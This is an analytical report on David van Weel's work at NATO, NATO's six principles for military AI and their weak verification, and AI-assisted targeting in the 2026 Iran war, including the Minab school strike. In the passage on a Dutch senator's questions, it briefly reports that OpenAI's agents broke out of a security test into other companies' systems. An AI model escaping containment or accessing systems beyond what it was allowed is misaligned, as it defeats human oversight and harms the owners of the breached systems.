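# David van Weel on NATO's AI strategy and emerging security threats

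## Van Weel's career and his case for military AI

David van Weel is a Dutch politician and former civil servant. From November 2020 to July 2024 he ran the part of NATO's staff that deals with new technology, cyber defence and hybrid threats (hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage and disinformation). In that post he presented NATO's first strategy on artificial intelligence to the public, and he has argued since then that democracies cannot keep AI out of their armed forces. He is now the Dutch minister of justice and security.

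Van Weel began his career as a naval officer. After the Naval Academy (1994–1999), he served on frigates, including a period as an exchange officer with the British Royal Navy. He then moved to the Ministry of Defence, where he worked on the operations in Afghanistan and Libya, nuclear policy and disarmament, and the defence budget. By 2014 he was the ministry's director for international affairs and operations. He advised Prime Minister Mark Rutte on foreign policy and defence from 2016 to 2020, according to his official NATO biography, *David van Weel*.

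He left NATO on 2 July 2024 to become minister of justice and security. He moved to foreign affairs on 5 September 2025 and returned to justice on 23 February 2026, in the cabinet of Rob Jetten. Some web pages still wrongly place him at NATO in 2026. The news agency report *Van Weel wil maatregelen tegen te lang bewaren persoonlijke data* (Nieuws.nl, 30 November 2026) names him as justice minister.

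Van Weel had less power as a NATO Assistant Secretary General than the title suggests. NATO's member states, the Allies, make its policy by consensus, so a text passes only if none of them objects. There were 30 Allies in 2021 and there are 32 now. An Assistant Secretary General heads a division of the international staff and can draft papers, put questions to the Allies and give speeches, but cannot adopt policy or vote on it. NATO described Van Weel as the Secretary General's "primary advisor" on his subjects, and he was an observer on the board of the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund that 24 Allies back.

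In April 2021, while NATO was preparing its AI strategy, Defense News reported that van Weel's officials were drawing up questions for the member states about whether a system falls within NATO's legal mandates, whether it is free of bias, and whether an operator can turn it off when it does something unexpected. The answers were up to the Allies. In van Weel's speeches, "we" therefore does not always express an agreed position. He was reporting a common position when he said that spring that "we" had agreed on the need for principles of responsible use, but his claim that "we" cannot stop a swarm of drones without AI was his own argument and does not commit any Ally to anything.

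### The argument of December 2021

Van Weel spoke about the drone swarm in a webinar at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, on 7 December 2021. He was there to introduce the AI strategy that the Allies had published in October. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported his remarks.

Van Weel started from the claim that AI is a "pervasive technology" that will affect everything NATO does. He compared keeping it out of defence to reserving the steam engine for commerce or refusing to supply the military with electricity.

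Van Weel's comparison is right but limited. He had set aside "the killer robot discussion" before making it, and the comparison can't settle that discussion. States have previously accepted a technology in their armed forces while banning one use of it. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, but a 1995 protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons forbids lasers designed to blind people. The precedent is hard to dismiss because states have also been discussing autonomous weapons under that convention.

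Van Weel also argued that governments had come late to AI. Companies developed it first, so regulation arrived after "the broad use and misuse of technology". He warned that armed forces that simply adopt commercial AI risk unforeseen consequences. He said governments should be "early to the party" to understand what new technologies mean for security, and denied that this amounted to militarising those technologies.

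Van Weel then described a swarm of drones that AI steers collectively towards a city or its water supply. On how NATO would defend against them, he said, "Well, we can't, frankly," because stopping that kind of AI takes AI. From this he concluded that military AI needs regulation, but that a government shouldn't over-regulate before it knows that it can defend itself within its own rules.

When people on panels repeatedly told Van Weel that they distrusted military AI, he replied that NATO is "a trusted user" whose 30 members all subscribe to democratic values. He also called for test centres that could verify whether a system follows the six principles in the new strategy.

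### Does the swarm rule out a ban?

Whether a ban would fail Van Weel's test depends on what it prohibits. A ban on all military AI would fail if the attacker ignored it and the defender didn't, but hardly anyone at the UN was asking for that. Six days after the webinar, Secretary-General António Guterres urged the states meeting in Geneva to restrict "certain types of autonomous weapons". According to a second report in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he meant weapons "that can choose targets and kill people without human interference". A system that shoots down drones above a reservoir is not meant to kill anyone, so a treaty along Guterres's lines could still allow it.

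The example is a stronger argument against a wider ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action, because an anti-swarm system that waited for a person to approve each shot would probably be too slow. Even then, the obvious fix is an exception for defence against unmanned targets, and the example does not show that a state needs autonomous weapons that target people.

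A stronger version of the argument, which Van Weel does not seem to have made, is that a treaty that permits interceptor drones may be unable to prevent attack drones. A drone that finds and rams other drones differs little from one that finds and rams trucks, and much of the difference is in software that an inspector can't see from outside. This would be a serious problem for anyone drafting such a treaty, but it is a problem of verification, and a hypothetical swarm is not evidence about what inspectors can verify.

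Van Weel was in the minority on the panel. Xiaolan Fu, a professor of technology and international development at Oxford, and Jonathan Kewley, who co-headed the technology group at the law firm Clifford Chance, both supported a treaty to "de-weaponize" AI. Fu said that even starting a dialogue would count as progress. Kewley said that AI might prove as toxic as a nuclear weapon or more so, and that it has no conscience unless somebody programs one in. He argued that AI weapons therefore need people in the loop, as nuclear weapons do, and he did not expect anyone to design them that way without a treaty that included China and the United States.

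Kewley and Van Weel were partly arguing about different things. Kewley wanted a person to make the decision to fire. Van Weel's swarm example shows at most that the defender needs AI, and a defender can use AI and still leave that decision to a person if there is time. Their disagreement depends on whether there is time, but the magazine records no exchange about it. Kewley's comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect, since inspectors can count warheads and weigh uranium but anyone can copy software. Van Weel's complaint that governments act too late supports Kewley's side at least as much as his own, because if rules always come after the misuse, that is a reason to negotiate before the weapons spread.

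The diplomacy in Geneva had the result Van Weel wanted, for reasons that had little to do with him. The conference works by consensus, the United States had already rejected a ban, and observers expected Russia to do the same.

Van Weel had told an Estonian Defence Ministry event that different rules could apply to different systems, depending on their use and degree of autonomy. An algorithm that sorts back-office data in Brussels would get less scrutiny than an autonomous weapon. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, had suggested a different approach that April. He thought regulators spent too much effort dividing autonomy into categories and matching them to use cases. He told Defense News that regulators should instead assume the machine can do everything, and then ask, "what role are humans supposed to play?"

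Van Weel's sliding scale is administratively sensible, since a payroll program doesn't need a weapons review. But Sauer's starting point has a large advantage because it won't become outdated as machines improve, while a rule based on what they can't yet do will need rewriting once they can.

### "Very rudimentary"

In 2021, van Weel called the AI of the time "very preliminary", "very rudimentary" and "by no means capable of making such important decisions". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he applied this even to AI that only enhances human decision-making.

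The US military had already gone further. In September 2021 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall disclosed that the service had used AI for automated target recognition in a live "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. In an exercise that October, AI analysis of satellite images reportedly cut the time for a targeting decision from as much as five hours to one and improved accuracy.

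By 2026 AI-assisted targeting was routine in a large war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and command. After a month the figure was 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In July the head of US Central Command reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November.

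The 2021 judgement, then, held for less than five years as a description of what armed forces would let AI do, but it has held up better as a warning. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review each target that meaningful human control becomes hard to ensure, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are two years old, though, and are weak evidence of how the version used in the war performed.

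The worst known episode, which is still disputed, was a strike on the first day that hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives 156 dead, 120 of them children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, attributed the strike to two US cruise missiles and saw reasonable grounds to call it a war crime. The school shared a block with Revolutionary Guards navy buildings, which Just Security treats as a lawful target. As of 26 November the Pentagon had not released its inquiry, so most of what the public knows about AI's role comes from unnamed sources.

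Here is what those sources say:

- Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven then listed it among the sites it recommended for the first day. Some Central Command staff put too much confidence in such recommendations, and no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site. This is Bloomberg's account, as EconoTimes relays it.
- The Pentagon's targeting platform carried warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored them for "expediency". CNN's sources said this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
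- Somebody had written down that the site was a school, and the military missed the note, as reported in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
- People are to blame and AI is not, in the view of the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who didn't compare them with older images had little reason to doubt the label.

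The headlines conflict more than the accounts do. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists reliance on Palantir's system as one of three contributing causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff. Nearly all the accounts cite outdated data, which people could have caught. It is still unclear how much Maven's speed, and the confidence it inspired, made them less likely to do so. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, but this is his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

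If Petraeus is right, the strike met Kewley's demand for a person in the loop, and a treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not have covered it. Sauer's question about what that person was supposed to do, and with how much time, fits the case much better. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the results afterwards, and that militaries rarely ask for tools that would prevent civilian harm. More software may be part of the remedy. According to The Decoder, targeting experts have suggested an automatic cross-check against public maps, with anomalies going to a human.

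Minab is more awkward for Van Weel's appeal to trust than for his call for verification. The campaign was US-Israeli, not a NATO operation, but the United States was among the 30 Allies whose values he had vouched for, and good values do not ensure that a database is up to date.

### The Eindhoven speech

On 13 November 2025, three and a half months before that war, Van Weel spoke as foreign minister at an AI summit in Eindhoven. *How to trust AI on the battlefield* (Van Weel, 2025), the speech he gave there, is the fullest later statement of his case.

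Van Weel compares AI to the tank instead of the steam engine. He said the British and French introduced tanks in the First World War but failed to think through how to use them, while the Germans did, which led to the Blitzkrieg. He concluded that using AI in security policy "is not a choice" but a necessity.

This analogy is better than the old one because it is about how an army uses a technology, not just whether it has it. In 1940 France had plenty of good tanks, but Germany concentrated its own, gave them radios and built its tactics around them. An army that buys AI and changes nothing else would repeat the French mistake. The speech leaves out that Germany won the campaign but went on to lose the war. Feldstein makes a similar complaint about Iran, where fast targeting did not lead to victory.

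Van Weel cited Ukraine, which he had visited a few weeks before, as present-day evidence. AI there analyses satellite and drone images, locates Russian positions, helps with cyber defence and supports autonomous drones and robots. He also said that AI had cut procurement times from two years to a few days. He gave no source for this, and wartime rules presumably also contributed to so large a cut. Some of the people who build autonomous drones are more reserved about them. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

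The second half of the speech has no counterpart in the reports of the 2021 webinar. Van Weel listed AI systems that might take over critical infrastructure or produce biochemical weapons. He asked whether humans will remain in control, whether "we" are building something we will later lose control of, and who can answer for life-and-death decisions. He left these questions open, coming nearest to an answer when he set a condition for new rules, that "there must always be interaction between humans and machines". This condition is very weak, because an officer who clicks through a thousand recommended targets in a day would meet it. Control would also require the officer to have the time, information and authority to say no.

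His policy was to "accelerate safely". For safety, he wanted international rules, which he compared to adjustable seat belts. For acceleration, he pointed to European computing centres and the chip-machine maker ASML, and warned that Brussels sometimes tends to act "like a Silicon Valley of regulation" and misses opportunities. He wanted new rules to be focused enough not to hinder innovation and strict enough to keep it ethical. Few people would disagree, and he gave no example of a rule that fails to do this. His complaint about Brussels is also odd in a speech about the battlefield, because the EU's AI Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes. It makes more sense if applied to dual-use companies, which sell to both civilian and military customers and have to follow the civilian rules.

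Much had changed since 2021. Van Weel no longer spoke of drones as a hypothetical threat, but cited a recent incursion into Belgian airspace by drones that he described as AI-controlled. He also no longer used the word "rudimentary". He had once called NATO a trusted user, but now he brought up a failure of his own state, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm wrongly profiled parents as fraudsters. He also said that he understood Kewley's comparison with the atomic bomb. His role had changed too, since a foreign minister speaks for an Ally and can withhold its consent. He still argued that armed forces must use AI and that the rules must leave them room to do so, and his proposals still did not include a treaty against autonomous weapons.

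### REAIM and the promised strategy

The international rules he had in mind run largely through REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. The latest took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, in his last weeks as foreign minister, and it went badly. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed the final declaration on the day, reports Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. More than 50 had endorsed the text from The Hague in 2023 and more than 60 the one from Seoul in 2024, by the count in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). China and the United States both stayed out, which had not happened before. (Waldersee has China outside the earlier texts as well; RSIS, which goes through the summits one by one, says that it endorsed the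 first.)

More countries have since signed, bringing the total to 45, according to the list that Spain's Foreign Ministry publishes as *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The signatories include the Netherlands and 23 other Allies. The eight Allies that have not signed are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Poland and the three Baltic states border Russia, but so do Finland and Norway, which signed.

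The REAIM declaration is not binding, but it says more about human control than Van Weel did in Eindhoven. Under the declaration, responsibility lies with states and individuals, never machines, and systems that help with decisions should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The amount of human involvement needed depends on the context, including the operator's training and fatigue. The declaration also calls for testing, audit trails and reviews after the fact, much the same list as Lewis's. It leaves out a proposal from REAIM's expert commission for a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. It also notes the "ongoing work" of the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons, a subject UN experts first met to discuss in 2014.

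Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans told Waldersee that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each fears that restraint will leave it weaker than its adversaries, even if all of them would be safer with restraint. This generalises the drone swarm example and partly explains the signatures. When the summit closed, nobody had announced a fourth summit. The Netherlands and South Korea are also working through the UN General Assembly, where their 2025 resolution called for three days of informal talks in Geneva, scheduled for June 2026.

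Van Weel had also told his Eindhoven audience that he was working with other ministries on an international AI strategy, and that the Netherlands was among the first countries to do so. It is unclear whether that strategy ever appeared. The cabinet did publish a 28-page general vision on AI from the digital economy minister, Willemijn Aerdts, on 6 November 2026, which one opposition leader called "a toothless tiger". The document names Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as partners, and its only funding figure is €120 million that the cabinet had already set aside, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*.

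Public statements on AI by Van Weel are hard to find for 2026, but others have asked him about it. On 25 September a Dutch senator submitted questions to five members of the government, including the justice minister, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a security test and into other companies' systems. Nicolaï (2026), in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*, asked whether Dutch security law can cope with a danger caused by a company's AI acting autonomously, with no hostile person or state behind it. In December 2024 the Dutch intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator had rated the chance that such a danger would affect national security as "very slight". Nicolaï asked whether the government still holds that view.

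## NATO's AI strategy, its six principles and how they are checked

NATO already had principles for military AI, which Van Weel had helped to bring about, when he asked for international rules in Eindhoven. The AI strategy of October 2021 sets them out in six short paragraphs. How far they restrain anyone depends on who checks that they are followed, and NATO has made much less progress on checking than on the principles themselves.

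### From March to October 2021

Van Weel told Defense News on 4 March 2021 that NATO would have an AI strategy by the summer. Defence ministers had just endorsed a wider plan for emerging technologies, and AI and data came first. He expected common technical standards, guidance on responsible use and something on export controls, according to C4ISRNET's *Artificial intelligence leads NATO's new strategy for emerging and disruptive tech* (2021). VentureBeat's *NATO launches AI strategy and $1B fund as defense race heats up* reports that he told Politico the same month that the strategy would give Allies a platform for testing their AI.

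The Allies were asked in April about legal mandates, bias and the off switch. Van Weel also wanted an operator to be able to ask what an autonomous vehicle is doing and why. Accountability was also likely to be debated, since someone has to decide whether the manufacturer or the operator is responsible for an accident. For industry, he had in mind a menu of "quantifiable" principles, so that a company could work out which ones its product could meet. These details are in C4ISRNET's *NATO tees up negotiations on artificial intelligence in weapons* (2021).

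NATO missed its summer target for the strategy. It was still "finalizing" the text in July, and defence ministers agreed to it on 21 October, as NATO (2021) announced.

Five of the six principles closely match the concerns of that April, and only reliability has no obvious counterpart. The Pentagon had adopted similar principles in 2020, so the list can't simply be credited to Van Weel. Both texts require "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" in the principle on keeping a system under control. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the Pentagon did not specify a role for humans in that principle. NATO's version adds "appropriate human-machine interaction", which is close to the condition Van Weel set in Eindhoven four years later. No public document shows who proposed the addition.

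The record shows that Van Weel announced the strategy, put questions to the Allies and later explained the result, including to reporters on 27 October, according to Tigner in *NATO counting on complex policy interaction to get the technology it needs*. It doesn't show who drafted which passage or what the Allies struck out.

NATO released only a summary of the strategy, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out. Van Weel was proud of even that much openness. He said in September 2022 that NATO had tried to make as much as possible unclassified because secrecy gains little trust, an approach he called "very not-NATO-like", according to Defense One's *NATO Readies Strategy To Steer Use Of Autonomy* (2022). He has a point, since anybody can read the principles. But the summary contains nothing on export controls, and an outsider can't tell whether the Allies dropped the idea or kept it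 classified. The principles also contain no numbers, so the quantifiable menu had gone by October, at least from the public version.

### What the Allies agreed

The strategy has four aims: to set an example in the responsible use of AI, to adopt AI faster and in ways that let Allied forces work together, to protect the Allies' own AI and their ability to innovate, and to guard against malicious use of AI by states and others.

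The six Principles of Responsible Use serve mainly the first aim. In the summary that NATO published, both the Allies and NATO itself "commit" to them, for every AI application that they develop or consider deploying:

- Lawfulness: developers and users follow national and international law, including humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law "as applicable". This creates no new legal duty.
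- Responsibility and accountability: people use appropriate judgement and care, and there is always a human who is clearly responsible.
- Explainability and traceability: the system is "appropriately understandable", and reviewers at NATO or in a national administration can examine its sources and the procedures behind it.
- Reliability: the system has an explicit, well-defined use, and its owners test its safety, security and robustness within that use for as long as it is in service.
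- Governability: the system does what its makers intended and allows appropriate human-machine interaction. People can detect unintended consequences, and can disengage the system or switch it off if it misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users take active steps to minimise unintended bias in the system and its data. The summary mentions gender, ethnicity and personal attributes.

The table uses van Weel's contrast between an algorithm in a Brussels back office and an autonomous weapon to illustrate what these commitments would mean in practice. It does not come from NATO. In its hypothetical examples, the algorithm decides which incoming reports an analyst reads first, and the weapon is a self-driving armed vehicle that fires at military vehicles it recognises.

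| Principle | Sorting algorithm | Armed autonomous vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Privacy and record-keeping rules | Law of armed conflict: telling military targets from civilian ones, and avoiding excessive civilian harm |
| Responsibility and accountability | The head of the office that uses it | The commander who sends it out, and whoever approved it for service |
| Explainability and traceability | An analyst can look up the next day why a report ranked low | The operator needs a reason within seconds, and investigators need a log that survives the wreck |
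| Reliability | Trials on last year's reports | Trials in rain and smoke, under jamming, and against an enemy trying to fool it |
| Governability | Staff switch it off and read everything themselves | A way to stop it that still works when the radio link fails |
| Bias mitigation | English reports should not outrank equally urgent Turkish ones | A farmer's pick-up should not count as military because fighters drove pick-ups in the training images |

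The demands differ most on governability. Switching off the sorting algorithm slows the office's work for an afternoon. There may be no good rule for what the vehicle should do when it loses contact. If it halts, the enemy can stop it with a jammer, and if it carries on, nobody can call it back.

NATO's text covers both machines with the same six paragraphs and includes none of these differences. Three of the principles contain "appropriate" or "appropriately", and Van Weel's sliding scale depends on that word, but a developer can't tell from it how well an operator has to understand a machine gun.

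The principles also do not rule out autonomous weapons. Governability requires that people can step in when a system behaves in unintended ways, but not that they approve each target. A vehicle that selects and attacks the kind of target its makers had in mind is behaving as intended, so a government could accept all six principles and still oppose the treaty that Van Weel's fellow panellists wanted.

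The line between office tools and weapons is also less firm than Van Weel made it sound. A tool that ranks reports becomes part of a weapon system once somebody connects its output to a target list. The school in Minab was on such a list because of an old label in a database, and maintaining a database is back-office work. The reliability principle is the best protection here. If a tool has an explicit and well-defined use, putting it to a new one ought to trigger new tests, provided somebody notices the change.

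### Test centres and the Review Board

"Principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well," Van Weel said at the December 2021 webinar, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He wanted developers to apply the principles throughout, from the first idea to delivery. He proposed test centres, some of them existing ones, beside universities, where Allies that develop AI together could verify it against NATO protocols and standards. He admitted that this was "not a world standard yet", but hoped 30 countries buying to the same rules would shape the industry.

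In the strategy itself the Allies had been vaguer, writing that national test centres "could" support NATO's ambitions under DIANA, its new accelerator programme for start-ups, and would develop best practices. DIANA had built a network of 182 affiliated test centres by March 2024. But these serve start-ups in many fields, and a laboratory that can test a quantum sensor can't necessarily judge whether a neural network is explainable.

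The second part of the plan was the Data and AI Review Board (DARB), a committee that defence ministers agreed to set up on 13 October 2022 (NATO, 2022). Each member state nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, business or civil society. The first members included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethicists. Finland and Sweden took part before they joined the Alliance.

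The board works mainly through toolkits of guidance and forms that help project teams apply the principles. It may have had existing material to draw on, since the Pentagon was building a library of interactive guides to responsible AI. According to Breaking Defense, Matthew K. Johnson, who ran that work, said versions for other users, including foreign allies, were out or on the way.

Within the NATO Enterprise, which covers NATO's own bodies and commands but not its members' armed forces, the people who run AI projects periodically assess their own adherence to the principles. This makes a team write down who is responsible and what the system is for, and shows the team when it doesn't know. But Van Weel had asked for verification, which normally involves someone other than the project's owner.

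The board's most important product was meant to be a certification standard. Work on it began at the first meeting, on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected to finish by the end of that year. The standard was to turn the principles into "concrete checks and balances", notably on governability, traceability and reliability. In the board's founding document, NATO calls it a process standard, which normally sets out how a team must build, document and review a system but doesn't set a minimum performance score. A targeting program could therefore be certified and still misidentify many objects, as long as its makers had measured the errors and someone had signed off on them.

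No public record shows that the board ever finished the standard, or that anybody has used it:

- In May 2024, five months after the deadline, an adviser in Van Weel's division gave a public presentation on this work. The milestones in Nguyen (2024), in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, include the creation of the board but no standard.
- The NATO Library's list of AI news has an item for the start of the work and none for its completion.
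- The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), a web page updated on 30 November 2026, likewise has the start and no end. NATO found room on that timeline for the launch of a web portal.

The board's work on the standard may have stalled or turned into something looser, such as templates. The board could also have finished it and kept it internal, but that seems less likely, because the standard was meant to help industry and reassure the public, and a company can't build to a standard it hasn't seen. NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard "once issued", so until then they have the principles and their self-assessments.

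The Allies would still have leeway if the standard were finished, because they "may choose to use" the board's toolkits and take up its recommendations "on a voluntary basis". The board has no mandate to inspect a national weapon or investigate a strike. It must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. That is an odd instruction for a body that is supposed to carry out checks, but it is understandable from ministers who fear falling behind.

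The Allies committed themselves to the principles for their own AI as well as NATO's, but the only compulsory checks are on NATO's AI, and most of the alliance's weapons belong to its members. The United States was bound by this commitment when it attacked Iran, but it is left to judge for itself whether it kept the commitment at Minab.

Van Weel seems to have hoped for more. In September 2022, speaking about a coming document on autonomous systems, he mentioned "common standards that we expect all the allies to adhere to". Ministers approved that document, the autonomy implementation plan, on the same day they approved the Review Board. In the plan, NATO applies the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI, with the board's help. It also aligns itself with guiding principles states endorsed in Geneva in 2019, under which humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons. The plan lists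 common standards as one of the outcomes the Allies want to reach. Another is a shared "characterisation" of autonomous systems, the kind of classification that Frank Sauer had warned would take up too much of regulators' effort.

Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, has said that the board exists to make the principles more than theory by giving guidance and setting limits, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. The board does give guidance, but any limits would apply only inside NATO's own organisation, since an Ally can decline its recommendations.

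### The 2024 revision and after

NATO leaders endorsed a revised strategy in Washington on 10 July 2024, eight days after Van Weel left. His division had been working on it while he was there, so it is partly his work too.

Generative AI, which produces text, code and images, prompted the revision. In the new text, the Allies warn of disinformation but also call it "vital" for NATO to use such tools "as soon as possible", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). They kept the six principles and expanded the list of desired outcomes from six to nine. NATO now wants trained staff, assessment templates, continuous monitoring of AI trends and an alliance-wide system for testing and verification that would draw on DIANA's centres.

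The most useful addition may be the Allies' agreement to take "measurable steps" towards integrating AI through the NATO Defence Planning Process, in which NATO sets targets for what each member's forces should be able to do. The process gives NATO more influence over national forces than the Review Board has. But nobody has attached a similar measure to the principles.

According to the revised strategy, NATO still needed to better understand which testing services and "skilled testers" existed, nearly three years after Van Weel described his test centres.

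Keeping the principles unchanged also left a problem, because reliability depends on an explicit, well-defined use. A program that finds tanks in photographs has one. But in the revised strategy the Allies describe the newest models as "multi-purpose", and a chatbot that a staff officer can ask about anything has no well-defined use to test it in. NATO could define one for each deployment (summarising reports, say, but never proposing targets) and test the chatbot for that use, but then someone has to stop officers from asking it for more. Explainability is no easier to achieve, and Nguyen's slides, from two months before the revision, list "still a black box" among the main challenges of AI.

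Since then NATO has put most of its public effort into speed. Under a plan that leaders endorsed in The Hague in June 2025, Allies should bring new technology into their forces within 24 months. According to NATO, they aim to complete testing, verification and integration within about 12 months of finding a promising product. Testing to a deadline can still be careful, and a good certification standard would have helped Allies meet it. Without one, each government decides how much checking fits into the year. The same plan includes new NATO "standards of approval" for technology in general, which suggests that NATO is aware of the gap.

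There are few traces of the principles themselves from 2025 and 2026. NATO's website still presents them as policy, with the board as the "focal point" of its efforts on responsible AI, and the NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) has an appendix on them. In March 2026 a NATO test range in Latvia started its first campaign to test and verify uncrewed systems. This is the closest NATO has come to what Van Weel described in 2021, although its brief announcement of the campaign doesn't mention the six principles. In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), issued in July, NATO leaders announced that they were "adopting powerful AI models" but didn't mention the principles. The declaration is only six paragraphs long, so the omission isn't very significant.

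A system that NATO itself runs would be a better test. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, the software that the United States later used in Iran, for its operations command. That purchase falls within the NATO Enterprise, where the principles are supposed to apply most strongly. A published assessment of the system against the six principles would show how thorough the checks are, but none seems to exist.

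Some Allies check themselves against their own lists of principles. The UK Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2022, and its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports on its progress with responsible AI. NATO has published less about itself. With separate lists, two Allies fighting side by side may have checked their systems against different principles, which is the problem that common principles were supposed to solve.

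### Too general?

Roy Lindelauf and Herwin Meerveld, two Dutch defence researchers, argued in 2025 that the principles are too general for particular operations. The armed vehicle supports their argument, because its commander cannot work out from a principle of "appropriate" judgement and care whether it may fire in a village at dusk with a poor radio link.

The best reply is that NATO meant the principles only as a "baseline" for more detailed practices, and that 30 governments, each with a veto, were unlikely to agree on rules for cases as specific as a village at dusk. General wording also stays usable for longer. The six principles were not edited after ChatGPT arrived, while a detailed rulebook from 2021 would by now have many gaps. But the reply only works if somebody writes the detailed practices. The certification standard and the toolkits were supposed to provide them, and as long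 as the standard is missing, Lindelauf and Meerveld have the stronger argument. National rules of engagement fill some of the gap, as they did before the principles existed.

Another criticism, from a January 2025 preprint, is that the principles overlook integrators, the people who build AI components into larger systems. An integrator may combine a vision model from one company, a map from another and a vehicle from a third. Even if each part passes its own tests, the combination can fail, for example because the model was trained on daylight photographs and the vehicle drives at night.

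NATO can fairly answer this from its own texts. The Allies promised to apply the principles at every stage of a system's life, and integration is one of those stages. In 2024 they also listed the technical and governance problems of using civilian products for military purposes among the issues that merit NATO's attention. But the principles require "clear human responsibility" without specifying whether it lies with the developer, the integrator or the commander. When a system has all three, each can reasonably believe that one of the others did the checking. A certification standard could fix this with little extra effort by requiring the integrator to sign off on tests of the whole system.

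## The technology race, the DIANA accelerator and the NATO Innovation Fund

Van Weel thought NATO needed far more suppliers that may never have sold anything to an army, such as companies that make vision models for vehicles, because most new technology no longer came from defence research. While he was at NATO, it set up two bodies to find such companies. DIANA is an accelerator that gives start-ups grants and training, and the NATO Innovation Fund buys shares in them.

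In a May 2024 interview with Hawser (2024), *How can NATO regain its technological and innovative edge?*, van Weel said that the internet and GPS had come out of defence programmes, but that governments then cut their research budgets, left universities to find their own business models and asked private investors to pay for start-ups. Western and allied universities still produced the best technology, he said, but companies developed it for a global commercial market in which "defence is not top of mind". In 2022 he had joked to the news site Sifted that Amazon could bring him a package wherever he was, while the military ran its logistics on diesel trucks and Excel spreadsheets. He also told Davies, in *How NATO is harnessing disruptive tech to tackle modern warfare*, that soldiers often don't know which technologies are coming and inventors don't know what soldiers need.

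This account fits Europe better than the United States, which still has DARPA, the Pentagon research agency whose computer network grew into the internet.

### China

Van Weel told Politico in March 2021 that China had a "seamless flow of these new technologies" from private companies into defence. He wasn't sure that the Chinese were having the same debates about responsible use, and said they were "definitely not applying our democratic values". The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Building the AI International Accord* reproduces the passage.

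Van Weel offered no evidence there for "seamless", which is a strong claim. The Allies' problem does not seem to have been a shortage of private money. Between 2020 and 2022, venture investors put $166 billion into American deep tech (companies built on new science or engineering), $52 billion into European and $34 billion into Chinese, according to Jorge Ricart (2023), in *NATO Defense Innovation and Deep Tech*, an analysis for the think tank Carnegie Europe. These figures would not include all Chinese state funding. But if China had an advantage, it probably lay in getting inventions into its armed forces, as Van Weel said, and giving start-ups more money would not by itself make the Allies better at that.

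Van Weel told Sifted that NATO had to prove to founders that it would use AI in line with democratic values. This is a practical argument for NATO's six AI principles, since a good AI company has plenty of other customers and can refuse to work with an army it distrusts. He did not conclude that NATO should drop its own debates to keep up in the technology race.

### Foster and protect

NATO responded to the technology race with its February 2021 strategy for emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs), the broader plan from which its AI strategy grew. It aimed to foster new technology through closer ties with innovation hubs and new ways of funding them, and to protect the Allies' investments from outside influence and export problems. The strategy covered seven fields: AI, data and computing, autonomy, quantum technology, biotechnology, hypersonic technology and space. NATO planned to eventually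 give each field its own strategy.

Van Weel told C4ISRNET that much of the work was keeping all Allies "on the same hymn sheet" so that their new equipment could work together. The text was internal, but he promised a "public-friendly version".

The two goals can conflict because a start-up needs investors, who want to know what they are buying. DIANA's challenges contain nothing classified, but Jorge Ricart pointed out that some of a company's work may become classified as it advances. The company can then show investors less. She also complained that NATO did not distinguish between "emerging" and "disruptive" technologies. By 2023 NATO's list had grown to nine fields, including new materials and energy, and a ministry can't tell from a list that long what to buy first.

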